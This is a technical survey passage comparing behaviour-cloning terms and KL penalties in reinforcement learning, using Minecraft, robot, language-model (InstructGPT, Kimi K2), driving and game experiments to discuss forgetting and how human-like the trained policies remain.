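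The loss included a KL penalty for departing from the frozen cloned policy, of the same form as the one that worked best in NetHack. After about 1.3 million episodes, the agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of episodes, compared with 57% for people given the same goal. It found diamonds in almost 20% of episodes, compared with 15% for people, and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%, compared with 12%.

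Without the penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 episodes. The agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, the first items in the series. Baker and colleagues think it forgot how to make a wooden pickaxe, a skill it had copied but not yet used for reward, while it was learning to gather wood. This fits the imperfect cloning gap, with the wooden pickaxe as a far state.

The evidence is weaker than in NetHack because the team trained only one agent in each condition and did not test separately whether the pickaxe skill had disappeared. The agent without the penalty also had a lower learning rate, which may explain part of the gap. At the normal rate, it did not even learn to collect logs, so the team tried five rates and used the best, which was about a seventh of the normal one.

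The penalty also helped the agent explore. It replaced the entropy bonus, so when the agent had no reason to prefer one action over another, it tended to act like a human player rather than at random. This made it more likely to find the next item. The run without the penalty lacked both this benefit and the protection against forgetting.

Baker and colleagues found that a high weight on the penalty stopped the agent from improving and a low one did not protect its skills. They therefore started the weight at 0.2 and reduced it by 0.05% after each iteration, which halves it about every 1,400 iterations.

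### Robots that practise in simulation

More recent work shows forgetting on real robots, and its BC term is more directly comparable to the one in the Playhouse. In *RLinf-Co*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted to train robots by reinforcement learning in simulation, which is cheaper and safer than practising on real hardware. They copied the camera position and table layout in their simulator but did not try to match materials or lighting.

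Their method, RL-Co, has two stages. The policy first learns by supervised training on a mixture of real and simulated demonstrations. It then practises in simulation, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{real}}),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{real}}$ contains 20 to 50 demonstrations per task, recorded by people steering the real robot. The weight $\beta$ varied between 0.01 and 1, depending on the task and the model.

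The team tested four tasks on a real robot arm: putting an object in a container, pushing a cube of a named colour, opening a drawer and closing one. With the model OpenVLA, the average success rate was 64% for RL-Co, 40% for supervised training on real and simulated demonstrations, and 17% for supervised training on real demonstrations alone. With $\pi_{0.5}$, the averages were 66%, 46% and 27%.

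Better simulated demonstrations did not account for most of this gain. When Shi and colleagues gave the supervised method simulated data collected by a policy already trained with reinforcement learning, its success rate at opening the drawer rose from 10% to 20%, while RL-Co reached 65%. Each policy made only 20 attempts, but the difference is large.

The researchers tested $\pi_{0.5}$ on the task of putting an object in a container. They removed the real demonstrations from each stage in turn to see what they contributed.

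| Real demonstrations in the supervised stage | Real-data BC term during reinforcement learning | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 81.38% |
| Yes | No | 40.25% |
| No | Yes | 12.5% |
| No | No | 6.25% |

Removing the BC term during reinforcement learning halved the success rate on the real robot, even though success in simulation kept rising. The supervised policy had scored 69% on this task before any reinforcement learning, so training in simulation without the BC term made the policy considerably worse on the real robot.

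The robot's task was the same in simulation and in reality, but the camera images looked different. The forgotten skill was doing the task from real images, not a later part of it. Real images were the far states here, which simulated practice would never reach. A KL penalty on the agent's own states would have applied only to simulated images, so it could have protected real-world behaviour only indirectly, through the shared weights.

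Forgetting occurred even though the team had frozen the part of $\pi_{0.5}$ that processes images and language, so reinforcement learning changed only the part that produces actions. Freezing most of a large model is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting.

However, the BC term could not replace the supervised stage. When the policy had seen no real demonstrations before reinforcement learning began, its success rate was only 12.5%, even with the BC term. Shi and colleagues conclude that the term mainly preserves real-world skills the policy already has and adds little new learning.

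## Copying human data or staying near a frozen copy

Behaviour cloning (BC) on replayed data protected copied skills best in *Montezuma's Revenge* and the four-stage robot task, while a KL penalty on states the agent itself visited did best in NetHack. A BC term and a KL penalty can differ in which states they apply to and in the direction of the KL divergence, and designers can choose each separately.

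### Which states and which direction

A term can apply to recorded states, including ones the current policy never reaches, or to states from the policy's own rollouts. Rollouts contain no human actions to copy, so a term on them has to use another network's probabilities, usually those of a frozen reference policy.

The direction of the KL divergence determines which actions count most. Behaviour cloning minimises $\mathrm{KL}[h\,\|\,\pi]$, where $h$ is the distribution of human actions and $\pi$ is the policy. This divergence averages over human actions, so it becomes large if the policy almost never does something that people often do. Language-model training usually penalises $\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference policy. This averages over the policy's actions instead, so it becomes large if the policy often does something that the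 reference policy almost never does.

OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), had a penalty of this second form. The policy writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the training program subtracts from the reward

$$\beta \ln\frac{\pi(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{token})},$$

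where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. If the policy gave the token a probability of 0.5 and the reference policy gave it 0.1, the program subtracts $1.61\beta$. A token that the policy finds less likely than the reference policy does earns a small bonus. Averaged over many responses, these amounts add up to the KL divergence.

The table sorts several systems by the two choices. The OpenVLA penalty is from the robot experiments by Poyarkov and colleagues.

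| | From the human or reference distribution to the policy | From the policy to the reference distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded states | BC terms in the Playhouse and RL-Co; replayed BC in NetHack | None of these systems |
| The policy's own states | KL penalties in NetHack, Minecraft and OpenVLA | KL penalty in InstructGPT |

A system can also use more than one term. The Playhouse agent combined its BC term with a small KL penalty on its decisions about when to speak.

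### The best policy in a single situation

The effect of direction is easiest to see in a single situation where both terms use the same distribution $h$. Let $r(a)$ be the reward for action $a$.

With a BC term of weight $\lambda$, training maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) + \lambda\sum_a h(a)\ln\pi(a).$$

Giving action $a$ slightly more probability raises this total at a rate of $r(a)+\lambda h(a)/\pi(a)$. At the optimum the rate must be the same for every action the policy takes, because otherwise moving probability from one action to another would raise the total. Calling the common rate $\mu$ gives

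$$\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda h(a)}{\mu - r(a)},$$

where $\mu$ has the value that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

With a penalty of weight $\beta$ on the divergence from the policy to $h$, training maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,h].$$

Define a new distribution $\pi^*(a) = h(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting it into the objective gives

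$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,h] = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*].$$

A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. It multiplies each human probability by $e^{r(a)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

Suppose people choose action A 80% of the time and action B 20% of the time, while the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. With a BC term of weight 1, $\mu$ is 1.447, so A's probability is 0.8/1.447, or 55%. A KL penalty of weight 1 leaves A's human probability at 0.8 and multiplies B's by 2.718, giving 0.544. After rescaling, A's probability is 60%. The two methods give similar results at this weight but not at lower ones.

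| Weight | A's probability with the BC term | A's probability with the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 7.8% | 0.02% |
| 0.01 | 0.8% | Less than $10^{-40}$% |

Making the weight on the behaviour cloning (BC) term ten times smaller eventually makes A about ten times less likely, while the same reduction in the KL penalty's weight multiplies the exponent by ten.

This is because the KL penalty has a maximum here and the BC loss does not. A policy that always chooses B has a divergence of $\ln(1/0.2) = 1.61$ from the human distribution. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty is 0.16, much less than the extra reward of up to 1. The BC loss grows without limit as A's probability approaches zero, so the policy always keeps some chance of choosing A.

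The opposite happens with an action that people never take. Suppose people always choose A, and B again earns 1 more. A KL penalty from the policy to the human distribution is infinite if B has any probability, so the policy never chooses B, whatever the penalty's weight. With a BC term of weight 0.1, the best policy chooses B 90% of the time. The BC term keeps common human actions from disappearing but still allows new ones. In practice, a reference network gives nearly every action some probability, so the KL penalty discourages new actions without ruling them out.

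These formulas depend on the direction of the divergence, not on whether $h$ comes from people or a network. A penalty on $\mathrm{KL}[\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi]$ has the same optimum as the BC term, except that the reference policy's probabilities replace the human ones. So not every KL penalty lets common actions vanish.

As with the Playhouse loss weights, the effect of $\lambda$ or $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward, so a good weight is hard to carry over from one reward model to another. In *Lecture 10* of an online course on training language models, Lambert explains that, to deal with this, the first project to train language models on human preferences set a target for the KL divergence and adjusted $\beta$ during training. Each update raised $\beta$ by up to 2% if the divergence was too high and lowered it by up to 2% if the divergence was too low. More recent systems usually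 use a small fixed weight or no penalty.

### When the direction makes little difference

The two directions give almost the same value when the distributions are close. If the human probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and the policy's are 0.78 and 0.22, the divergence is about 0.0012 either way. If the policy's probabilities are instead 0.0002 and 0.9998, the divergence is 6.3 from the human distribution to the policy and 1.6 from the policy to the human distribution.

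This may explain a result in *MMVistaReason* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train specialised models on images and text. It then trained a single student model to match their probabilities on the student's own responses. Both directions worked about equally well, and both beat reinforcement learning on a mixture of all the tasks. The specialists and the student came from the same original model, so their probabilities were already fairly similar. But the experiment does not show how much the choice of states mattered, because it had no comparison on recorded responses.

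The direction of the KL divergence also predicts forgetting poorly. Minimising the divergence from a target distribution to the policy is often called mode-covering, because the policy has to give some probability to every mode, or cluster of common behaviours, in the target. The other direction is called mode-seeking, because the policy can concentrate on one mode. Reinforcement learning with the usual KL penalty is mode-seeking, as it minimises the divergence from the policy to $\pi^*$. In language models it forgets less than supervised training, although mode-seeking might seem likely to cause more forgetting.

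*Retaining by Doing* examines this puzzle with simple bell-shaped distributions. Supervised training could forget less than reinforcement learning when the starting policy had one mode, but reinforcement learning was more robust when the policy had several, as a language model probably does. Supervised training on new data covers the modes of that data, which may not include the old skills. A BC term on old data trains the model on the old behaviour directly, so the finding does not count against it.

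### A direct comparison on a robot model

Poyarkov and colleagues compared a KL penalty with a BC term on the OpenVLA robot model, using the pick-and-place task and the starting model from *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*. They froze the model's original weights and trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights.

They also trained one adapter on 2,000 demonstrations and froze it to make the reference policy. The KL penalty was $\mathrm{KL}[\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi]$ on the policy's own states, the reverse of the usual direction in language models. The BC term used the demonstrations directly. Both terms kept their full weight for the first 100,000 steps, then fell steadily to zero by step 300,000 and stayed there.

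The table gives success rates under the training conditions and under new conditions, averaged over changes to the images, the language and the actions required.

| Training | Steps of practice | Training conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | None | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| PPO | 1 million | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| PPO from the reference policy's weights | 1 million | 0.87 | 0.69 |
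| PPO with a BC term | 1 million | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 1 million | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| PPO | 2 million | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Both terms made training faster. With the KL penalty, the policy took 1 million steps to reach the level that plain PPO reached in 2 million. The BC term sped up training almost as much. Each method had only one or two training runs, so the 0.03 gap between them under new conditions could be due to chance. Under the training conditions, the 0.02 gap amounts to about one episode in the test set of 64.

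The two terms probably did more than prevent forgetting. The guided runs started from an adapter that had no effect yet, rather than from the reference policy, so the policy being trained could learn skills it lacked from the reference policy. In most other uses of a frozen reference policy, the trained policy starts as an exact copy, so the penalty is initially zero.

Starting from the reference policy's weights without either term worked less well. It did better than plain PPO on changes to images and language, but scored only 0.51 on changes to the actions required, compared with 0.67 for plain PPO. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that once an adapter has fitted the demonstrations closely, the movements it produces are harder to change with reinforcement learning. They did not combine this starting point with one of the terms, as the Playhouse agent did.

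They tried three starting weights for the KL penalty.

| Starting weight | Training conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, kept constant | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

The highest weight worked best, so an even higher one might have done better. Oddly, a weight of 0.1 gave worse results than plain PPO, which has no penalty and scored 0.75 and 0.64 after the same amount of practice. This could reflect variation between runs, which would also make the other comparisons less certain. The researchers report no search over weights for the BC term, so its weight may have been further from the best value.

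The experiment does not compare the two directions of the KL divergence, because both terms measure the divergence from a target distribution to the policy. Poyarkov and colleagues offer two explanations for the KL penalty's small lead. The penalty applies to the states the policy reaches, and it gives the policy the reference policy's probabilities for all actions instead of one demonstrated action. Training on the reference policy's probabilities in the demonstrated states would have separated these explanations, because it would differ from the KL penalty only in the states used.

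### Pretraining text in InstructGPT

InstructGPT provides stronger evidence that the states matter. Ouyang and colleagues started with GPT-3, a language model trained to predict internet text, and fine-tuned it to imitate demonstrations of good responses. They then trained it with PPO, using a reward model trained on human rankings. A KL penalty of weight 0.02 kept the policy near the imitation-trained model.

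People preferred the new models' responses, but the models had become worse at several standard tests. To fix this, the team added a term that rewards the policy for giving high probability to GPT-3's original training text:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}\bigl[\ln\pi(\text{text})\bigr].$$

Here $x$ is a customer's prompt, $y$ is the policy's response and $\gamma$ is the weight of the added term, which is 27.8 in the final models. The team called this method PPO-ptx. The added term has the same form as a BC term, but it uses ordinary texts rather than demonstrations of how to answer people. It preserves GPT-3's broader abilities, while the KL penalty keeps responses to customers near those of the supervised model.

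The table shows scores (higher is better) for the models with 175 billion parameters when the prompt included worked examples. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a scene.

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO with the KL penalty | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French–English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
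| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The pretraining text recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and about three-quarters of it on DROP and translation. It helped much less on DROP when the prompt contained no worked examples. There, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the PPO model 13.1 and the PPO-ptx model 15.2.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a stronger KL penalty could replace pretraining text. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, a pretraining weight of 20 or more reversed the performance losses on SQuADv2 and DROP. Without pretraining text, raising the KL weight 100-fold, from its normal value of 0.02 to 2, did not reverse them and greatly reduced the learned reward. The reference policy in this test was the original GPT-3 model, so skills already lost by the supervised model cannot explain the failure.

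The likely reason is that the KL penalty applied only to responses to customers' prompts. Few of those prompts resembled the reading tests, so matching GPT-3 on them did little to preserve GPT-3's performance on the tests. Pretraining text covers a much wider range of situations. But the two methods also differ in the direction of the divergence, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the situations covered.

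The KL penalty was still needed with the pretraining term. People rated the responses poorly when the KL weight was 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. The pretraining term also did not stop forgetting completely. When the team trained the small model for twice as long, its SQuADv2 and DROP scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

The added term also doubled the training time, because the team used eight pretraining examples for each reinforcement learning episode. With four per episode, the model often became worse at predicting pretraining text as training went on. In preliminary tests, using 32 led to better human ratings but took several times as long.

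Copying pretraining text during reinforcement learning can also bring back the pretrained model's faults. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter model gave true answers 55% of the time after PPO and 30% after PPO-ptx, close to GPT-3's 31%. The gap was much smaller for the largest model, which scored 76% after PPO and 71% after PPO-ptx. A plausible explanation is that text from the internet contains the misconceptions the test covers.

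### Selected data in Kimi K2

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Moonshot AI added a "PTX loss" while training its language model with reinforcement learning on many kinds of task. The loss used high-quality examples that the team had selected by hand, rather than random pretraining text. The team wanted to keep the model from forgetting this material and from overfitting to the limited set of reinforcement learning tasks. The report says the loss substantially improved performance across a broader range of domains, but gives no figures for a model trained without it.

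Kimi K2's reinforcement learning objective has no frozen reference policy. For each response $y$ to a problem $x$, it minimises

$$\left(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)-\tau\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward for several responses to the same problem, $\tau$ is a weight, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the recent version of the policy that wrote the responses. The loss is zero when

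$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))/\tau}.$$

This is nearly the same formula as for the usual KL penalty, but it compares the policy with one that keeps changing. In the example with actions A and B, suppose $\tau$ is 1 and each update reaches its optimum. A's probability falls from 80% to 60% after one update. The new policy then becomes $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so the next update starts from 60%. After ten updates, A has a probability of 0.02%, the same as with a fixed reference policy and a weight of 0.1. Such a term makes each update smaller but does not limit the total drift. In Kimi K2, the PTX loss ties the policy to something fixed, but only through the selected examples.

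Developers of other language models trained to use tools over many steps have also dropped the frozen reference policy. Lambert gives GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as examples, and says the main concern is now the gap between the policy in training and the slightly different version that produced the rollouts. When Lambert's team trained TMax, an agent that uses the command line, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. The team left the penalty out of the final version.

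## Whether the imitation term keeps behaviour human-like

A policy can keep a skill but stop using it the way a person would. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained agents to open a door with simulated robot hands. One agent succeeded 96% of the time, but it pressed the handle with the back of its hand and pulled the door without a proper grip. It was still rewarded because the reward depended on the door opening.

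Whether a BC term keeps behaviour human-like needs to be measured separately from skill. The experiments on forgetting measured skill, and a protective loss can preserve a robot's success rate while its movements change. In NetHack, the policy had learned from a program, so there was no human behaviour to preserve. The human evaluations of the 2022 Playhouse agent also measured whether the solver had succeeded.

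### Measuring human-likeness

The easiest measure to compute is the cloning loss on recordings kept out of training. The policy receives what the human solver saw, and researchers check how probable it makes the human's next action. The loss penalises reduced variety as well as strange behaviour. Suppose half of all people walk round a table to the left and half to the right. A policy that does the same has an average loss of 0.69. A policy that goes left 99% of the time has a loss of 2.31, even though people use both routes.

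Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Improvement with Style-Specific Demonstrations*, compare two policies by their total variation distance, averaged over situations $s$:

$$D(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\mathbb{E}_s\Bigl[\tfrac12\sum_a \bigl|\pi_1(a\mid s)-\pi_2(a\mid s)\bigr|\Bigr].$$

The distance is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never choose the same action. In the table example it is 0.49. A single action that the policy almost never takes can dominate the cloning loss, but not this distance, because the distance cannot exceed 1.

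Other measures compare whole movements. Guo and colleagues used dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses parts of one recording to line it up with another and then adds up the remaining differences. A slow person and a fast person who make the same movements therefore count as similar. They rescaled the result so that a random agent scores 0 and an agent as close to people as people are to each other scores 1. An agent trained on reward alone averaged −0.49 over four tasks, so its movements were less human-like than a random agent's.

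They also showed 19 evaluators a video of a person alongside one of an agent and asked which was the person. A perfect imitation would fool evaluators half the time. A cloned agent and the type of agent that opened the door with the back of its hand each fooled them 24% of the time across the four tasks. The clone had learned from fewer than 25 demonstrations per task and succeeded only 11% of the time. A policy trained on human data may not behave like a human if it copies people badly.

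Simple statistics can also make an agent's language look more human-like than it is. In DeepMind's *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, a cloned setter without vision gave instructions averaging 5.7 words, against 6.3 for people, and used a similar variety of words. But only 8% of the coloured objects it mentioned were in the room.

A more practical test is whether an agent succeeds alongside people, who rely on being able to predict what it will do. Live tests are expensive, and in driving they are dangerous, so researchers often pair the agent with recordings of people instead.

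### A learned reward for looking human

The 2020 DeepMind study is the closest of these experiments to the Playhouse method, because it combined a cloning loss on human recordings with a learned reward and measured both success and the prediction of human actions. Its reward came from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell human behaviour from the agent's. If the discriminator gives probability $D$ that a stretch of behaviour is human, the agent receives

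$$r=-\ln(1-D).$$

The reward is 0.11 when $D$ is 0.1, 0.69 when it is 0.5 and 2.30 when it is 0.9. The discriminator keeps learning while the policy trains, so the reward for the same behaviour can change. This method is a variant of generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL.

The discriminator received about a second of what the solver saw and read, but not the solver's movement commands. The researchers relied on the cloning loss to teach the actions and used the reward to guide the agent into situations like those human solvers reach. People usually do what the setter asks, so a reward for looking human also favours following instructions. In one episode, the setter asked for a white robot on the bed, and the reward rose when the agent found the robot and put it there. When the researchers changed the colour in the instruction to one that no robot in the room had, the discriminator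 gave little reward for the same images.

On the task of putting a named object on a bed, the agent learned nothing from this reward without cloning, even though the discriminator was trained on 40,498 successful human episodes. This is probably because an untrained agent is easy to tell from a person, so almost everything it does earns a reward near zero. The best results came from combining cloning, the learned reward and the additional losses for recognising objects and language. Every agent started from random weights, so the experiment shows that the reward works only if the policy is already roughly human-like. It does not show that a trained clone would stop behaving like a person if the cloning loss were removed.

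The group then trained agents on the full range of human instructions. Each row of the table adds one component to the row above. The second column shows how often human raters judged a solver successful, and the others show scores on scripted tasks.

| Training | Raters | Lift an object | Put one object near another | Say whether an object is in the room | Count objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
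| Cloning | 20% | 13% | 14% | 59% | 27% |
| With additional losses | 37% | 55% | 19% | 69% | 34% |
| With the learned reward | 47% | 76% | 32% | 61% | 32% |
| With setter replay | 57% | 79% | 37% | 72% | 28% |
| People | Over 90% | 93% | 65% | 80% | 85% |

The learned reward improved movement but not counting, and it made the agent somewhat worse at saying whether an object was present. In live sessions with people, the final agent succeeded 59% of the time, close to its 57% on replayed instructions.

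Both agents trained with the learned reward were worse than both cloned agents at predicting human actions in held-out recordings. Even the plain clone, which succeeded 20% of the time, predicted people better than the agent that succeeded 57% of the time. This happened even though the cloning loss was active throughout training and the reward favoured behaviour that looked human.

The difference has several possible explanations. The discriminator did not see movement commands, so the agent could earn reward for reaching a human-like situation through a different sequence of actions. Reinforcement learning may also have made the policy more decisive, as in the example of the table, without making it do anything strange. Part of the difference may come from the set-up. The reward-trained agents chose movements 15 times a second and repeated each one, while the group found that 30 choices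 a second worked better for agents trained without the reward. Predictions at the two rates may not be equally hard.

The agents were also not human-like at the start, so they did not strictly drift. Their ability to predict human actions improved during training but finished at a lower level. The result is still evidence that a BC term limits departures from human behaviour but does not prevent them.

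For example, suppose people always choose action A, although action B earns $\Delta$ more reward. With a BC term of weight $\lambda$, the best policy also always chooses A if $\Delta$ is at most $\lambda$. If $\Delta$ is larger, the policy chooses A with probability $\lambda/\Delta$, so it uses B half the time when $\Delta = 2\lambda$.

For movement, the 2022 Playhouse agent's training weighted cloning by 1 and reinforcement learning by 0.5, equivalent to a $\lambda$ of 2. An unusual way of grasping a duck would have to bring over 2 more reward than the human way before the policy adopted it. This threshold assumes that the situation is equally common in recordings and rollouts, and it doesn't exist in situations that no human solver reached.

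### Driving among recorded people

Driving experiments measure reward and human-likeness together more fully. They show how much less human-like a policy becomes when its reward is accurate but incomplete. Because their rewards are programmed, they do not show what happens when a learned reward misrepresents what people want.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained a driving policy by self-play, with copies of the policy controlling all the vehicles in simulated traffic scenes taken from real recordings. Each vehicle received a reward of 1 for reaching its destination, and the simulator removed it if it crashed or left the road. This reward does not depend on which side of the road a vehicle uses or how much distance it keeps. The copies can therefore learn habits, such as driving very close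 together, that work with each other but cause crashes with human drivers.

The researchers first cloned a policy $\tau$ from 30 minutes of human driving. They then trained the self-play policy $\pi$ with

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}[\tau\,\|\,\pi],$$

where $\lambda$ was 0.06. This is a KL penalty on the policy's own states, like the one that worked best in NetHack, and not a BC term on recordings. The table shows results on the 200 training scenes.

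| | Cloning | Self-play with penalty | Self-play alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 50% | 93% | 93% |
| Chose the same action as the person | 5.6% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Average displacement from the human path | 0.31 | 0.54 | 1.32 |
| Collisions among copies of the policy | 14% | 3% | 4% |
| Collisions among recorded people | 12% | 10% | 24% |

With the penalty, the policy reached its goal as often as without it and stayed much closer to human paths. The policy trained by self-play alone matched the person's action hardly more often than random guessing would, which is about 0.15% of the time with 651 possible actions. This drift was not visible in the reward curves, which looked similar with and without the penalty, even though divergence from the cloned policy stayed small with the penalty and kept growing without it.

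On 10,000 new scenes, the penalty reduced self-play's rate of collisions with recorded people from 27.3% to 14.7%. The clone collided about as often, at 14.4%, but reached its goal in 44% of attempts, compared with 76% for self-play with the penalty.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, applied the same idea on a much larger scale. They trained a new policy from random weights for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, with an added penalty of 1 for a collision or leaving the road. They also varied the amount of human driving used to train the frozen clone. The table shows results on new scenes where all other road users followed recorded paths.

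| Human driving | Reached the goal safely | Collisions caused by the agent | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 94.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 96.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 97.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 97.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

With thirty minutes of human driving data, the agent caused two-thirds fewer collisions. Overall success barely changed, partly because the agent left the road more often. In the 2024 experiments, agents also left the road more often as the penalty grew stronger, which Cornelisse and Vinitsky attribute to bad actions copied from the clone. With only ten minutes of human data, overall success fell by nearly three points.

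A realism score, which compares simulated driving with recorded traffic, rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and did not improve with more. A model trained mainly by imitation on the whole dataset scored higher, at 0.755, but caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes, more than twice the rate of the self-play policy with 30 minutes of data.

Without the penalty, much of the agent's departure from human driving was in its speed. It finished in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 with the penalty. Its average error was 13.3 metres along the direction of travel, mostly because it drove very fast, but only 2.4 metres sideways. The penalty reduced these errors to 5.6 and 1.3 metres. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the speed to discounting. The 2022 Playhouse agent was also faster than its clone, so its BC term did not fully preserve the human pace. Setters may well have welcomed the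 extra speed, but on a road other drivers have to predict when a car will arrive.

Success with recorded people does not guarantee success with real ones, because a recorded driver cannot brake or make room in response to the agent. Agents that Cornelisse and colleagues trained directly against recordings caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of the scenes with recorded people. When copies of those agents drove together and could react to each other, the rate rose to 0.8–1.2%. Training against the recordings had improved the agents' test performance more than their ability to drive among others who react.

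### Diplomacy and other games

The driving work built on research into games where playing well depends on what other players expect. In Diplomacy, a strategy board game about alliances and territory, agents that learn only by playing copies of themselves can develop conventions that work poorly with people.

Jacob and colleagues (2022) studied search (comparing possible moves before choosing one) with a KL penalty for departing from a model of human play. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, this method recovered human-like play in several games. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) used the same kind of penalty in Diplomacy during both search and reinforcement learning. Cornelisse and colleagues report that such agents coordinated better with human partners.

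The reward in these games is complete because the rules determine who wins. The human model mainly helps the agent choose among strategies that would all work against copies of itself. In the driving experiments, imitation also has to supply the parts of good driving that the reward omits. Cornelisse and Vinitsky caution that it may not be able to supply all of them.

### The cost of keeping a style

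Li and colleagues tested in games whether a policy can improve while keeping the style of the player it learned from. They copied programs, not people, so the results concern style in general and not human-likeness. Their method, MPPO, has no separate imitation loss. About 5% of the training data comes from the program's successful games, and PPO treats the program's moves as if the policy had made them. MPPO makes a recorded action more probable only if it turned out better than expected, whereas a BC term does so for every recorded action.

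In blackjack, the program won 40.8% of games. PPO alone raised this to 43.4% and ended at a total variation distance of 0.259 from the program. MPPO reached 42.8%, with a distance of 0.150. MPPO therefore stayed closer to the program's style, but its improvement in win rate was about a quarter smaller.

In Mahjong, MPPO did better than PPO alone on both win rate and distance from the demonstrations. Training began from a clone of a program that won 43.7% of games against a strong opponent. MPPO raised the win rate to 51.1%, while PPO alone lowered it to 36.7%. The program's recorded games include only the move it chose, so distance here is one minus the probability the policy gives to that move. The distance was 0.297 for MPPO and 0.678 for PPO alone, so on average they gave the program's move probabilities of about 70% and 32%. Since PPO alone played worse than the program, the demonstrations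 may have preserved skill as well as style, and this comparison cannot separate the two.

In a maze, MPPO preserved little of the demonstrated behaviour. A policy trained with games from a program that always followed the right-hand wall had a distance of 0.471 from that program, compared with 0.509 for PPO alone. The program's route was so inefficient that the policy had to abandon most of it to improve.

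Guo and colleagues limited their robot hands to short sequences of movements learned from people. For the strongest algorithm, this raised average similarity to human movement from 0.10 to 0.56, and the agent fooled evaluators 39% of the time instead of 24%. Average success fell from 68% to 52%. Success at hammering a nail fell from 100% to 56%, while success at opening the door fell only from 96% to 93%.

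Keeping behaviour human-like can also make learning more effective when the people being imitated are experts. Ju, Tauberschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control*, used data from professional drivers to train agents to drive a simulated racing car. They used cloning only before reinforcement learning, then rewarded the agents for staying close to a human driving line.

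Their method sets a minimum score for imitation and adjusts the weight of the imitation reward during training to maintain it. It also rewards the agent for its predicted path over the next few moments. The researchers compared the method with two fixed-weight imitation rewards, one based on distance from the human line and the other on a discriminator, as in DeepMind's 2020 study.

| Imitation during reinforcement learning | Lap time | Average distance from the human line |
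|---|---|---|
| Minimum imitation score, with prediction | 66.23 s | 0.29 m |
| Fixed weight, distance from the line | 66.96 s | 0.45 m |
| Fixed weight, discriminator | 66.78 s | 0.13 m |
| None | 67.21 s | 0.77 m |

The agent without an imitation reward was the slowest and the least human-like. The differences in lap time are large for this sport, where the two fastest drivers in qualifying are typically less than 0.2 seconds apart. Prediction may account for part of the new method's advantage, but the agent trained with the discriminator, which had no prediction, also beat the agent trained without imitation. However, Ju and colleagues could not reliably control the balance between speed and imitation by changing the discriminator's weight.

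Their fastest agent still drove differently from the human drivers where this saved time. At two points on the track, the human driver lifted off the throttle before braking, while the agent accelerated for longer. This counts as an error in any comparison with human actions, although reinforcement learning is meant to find such improvements.

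## What the imitation term does when the learned reward is wrong

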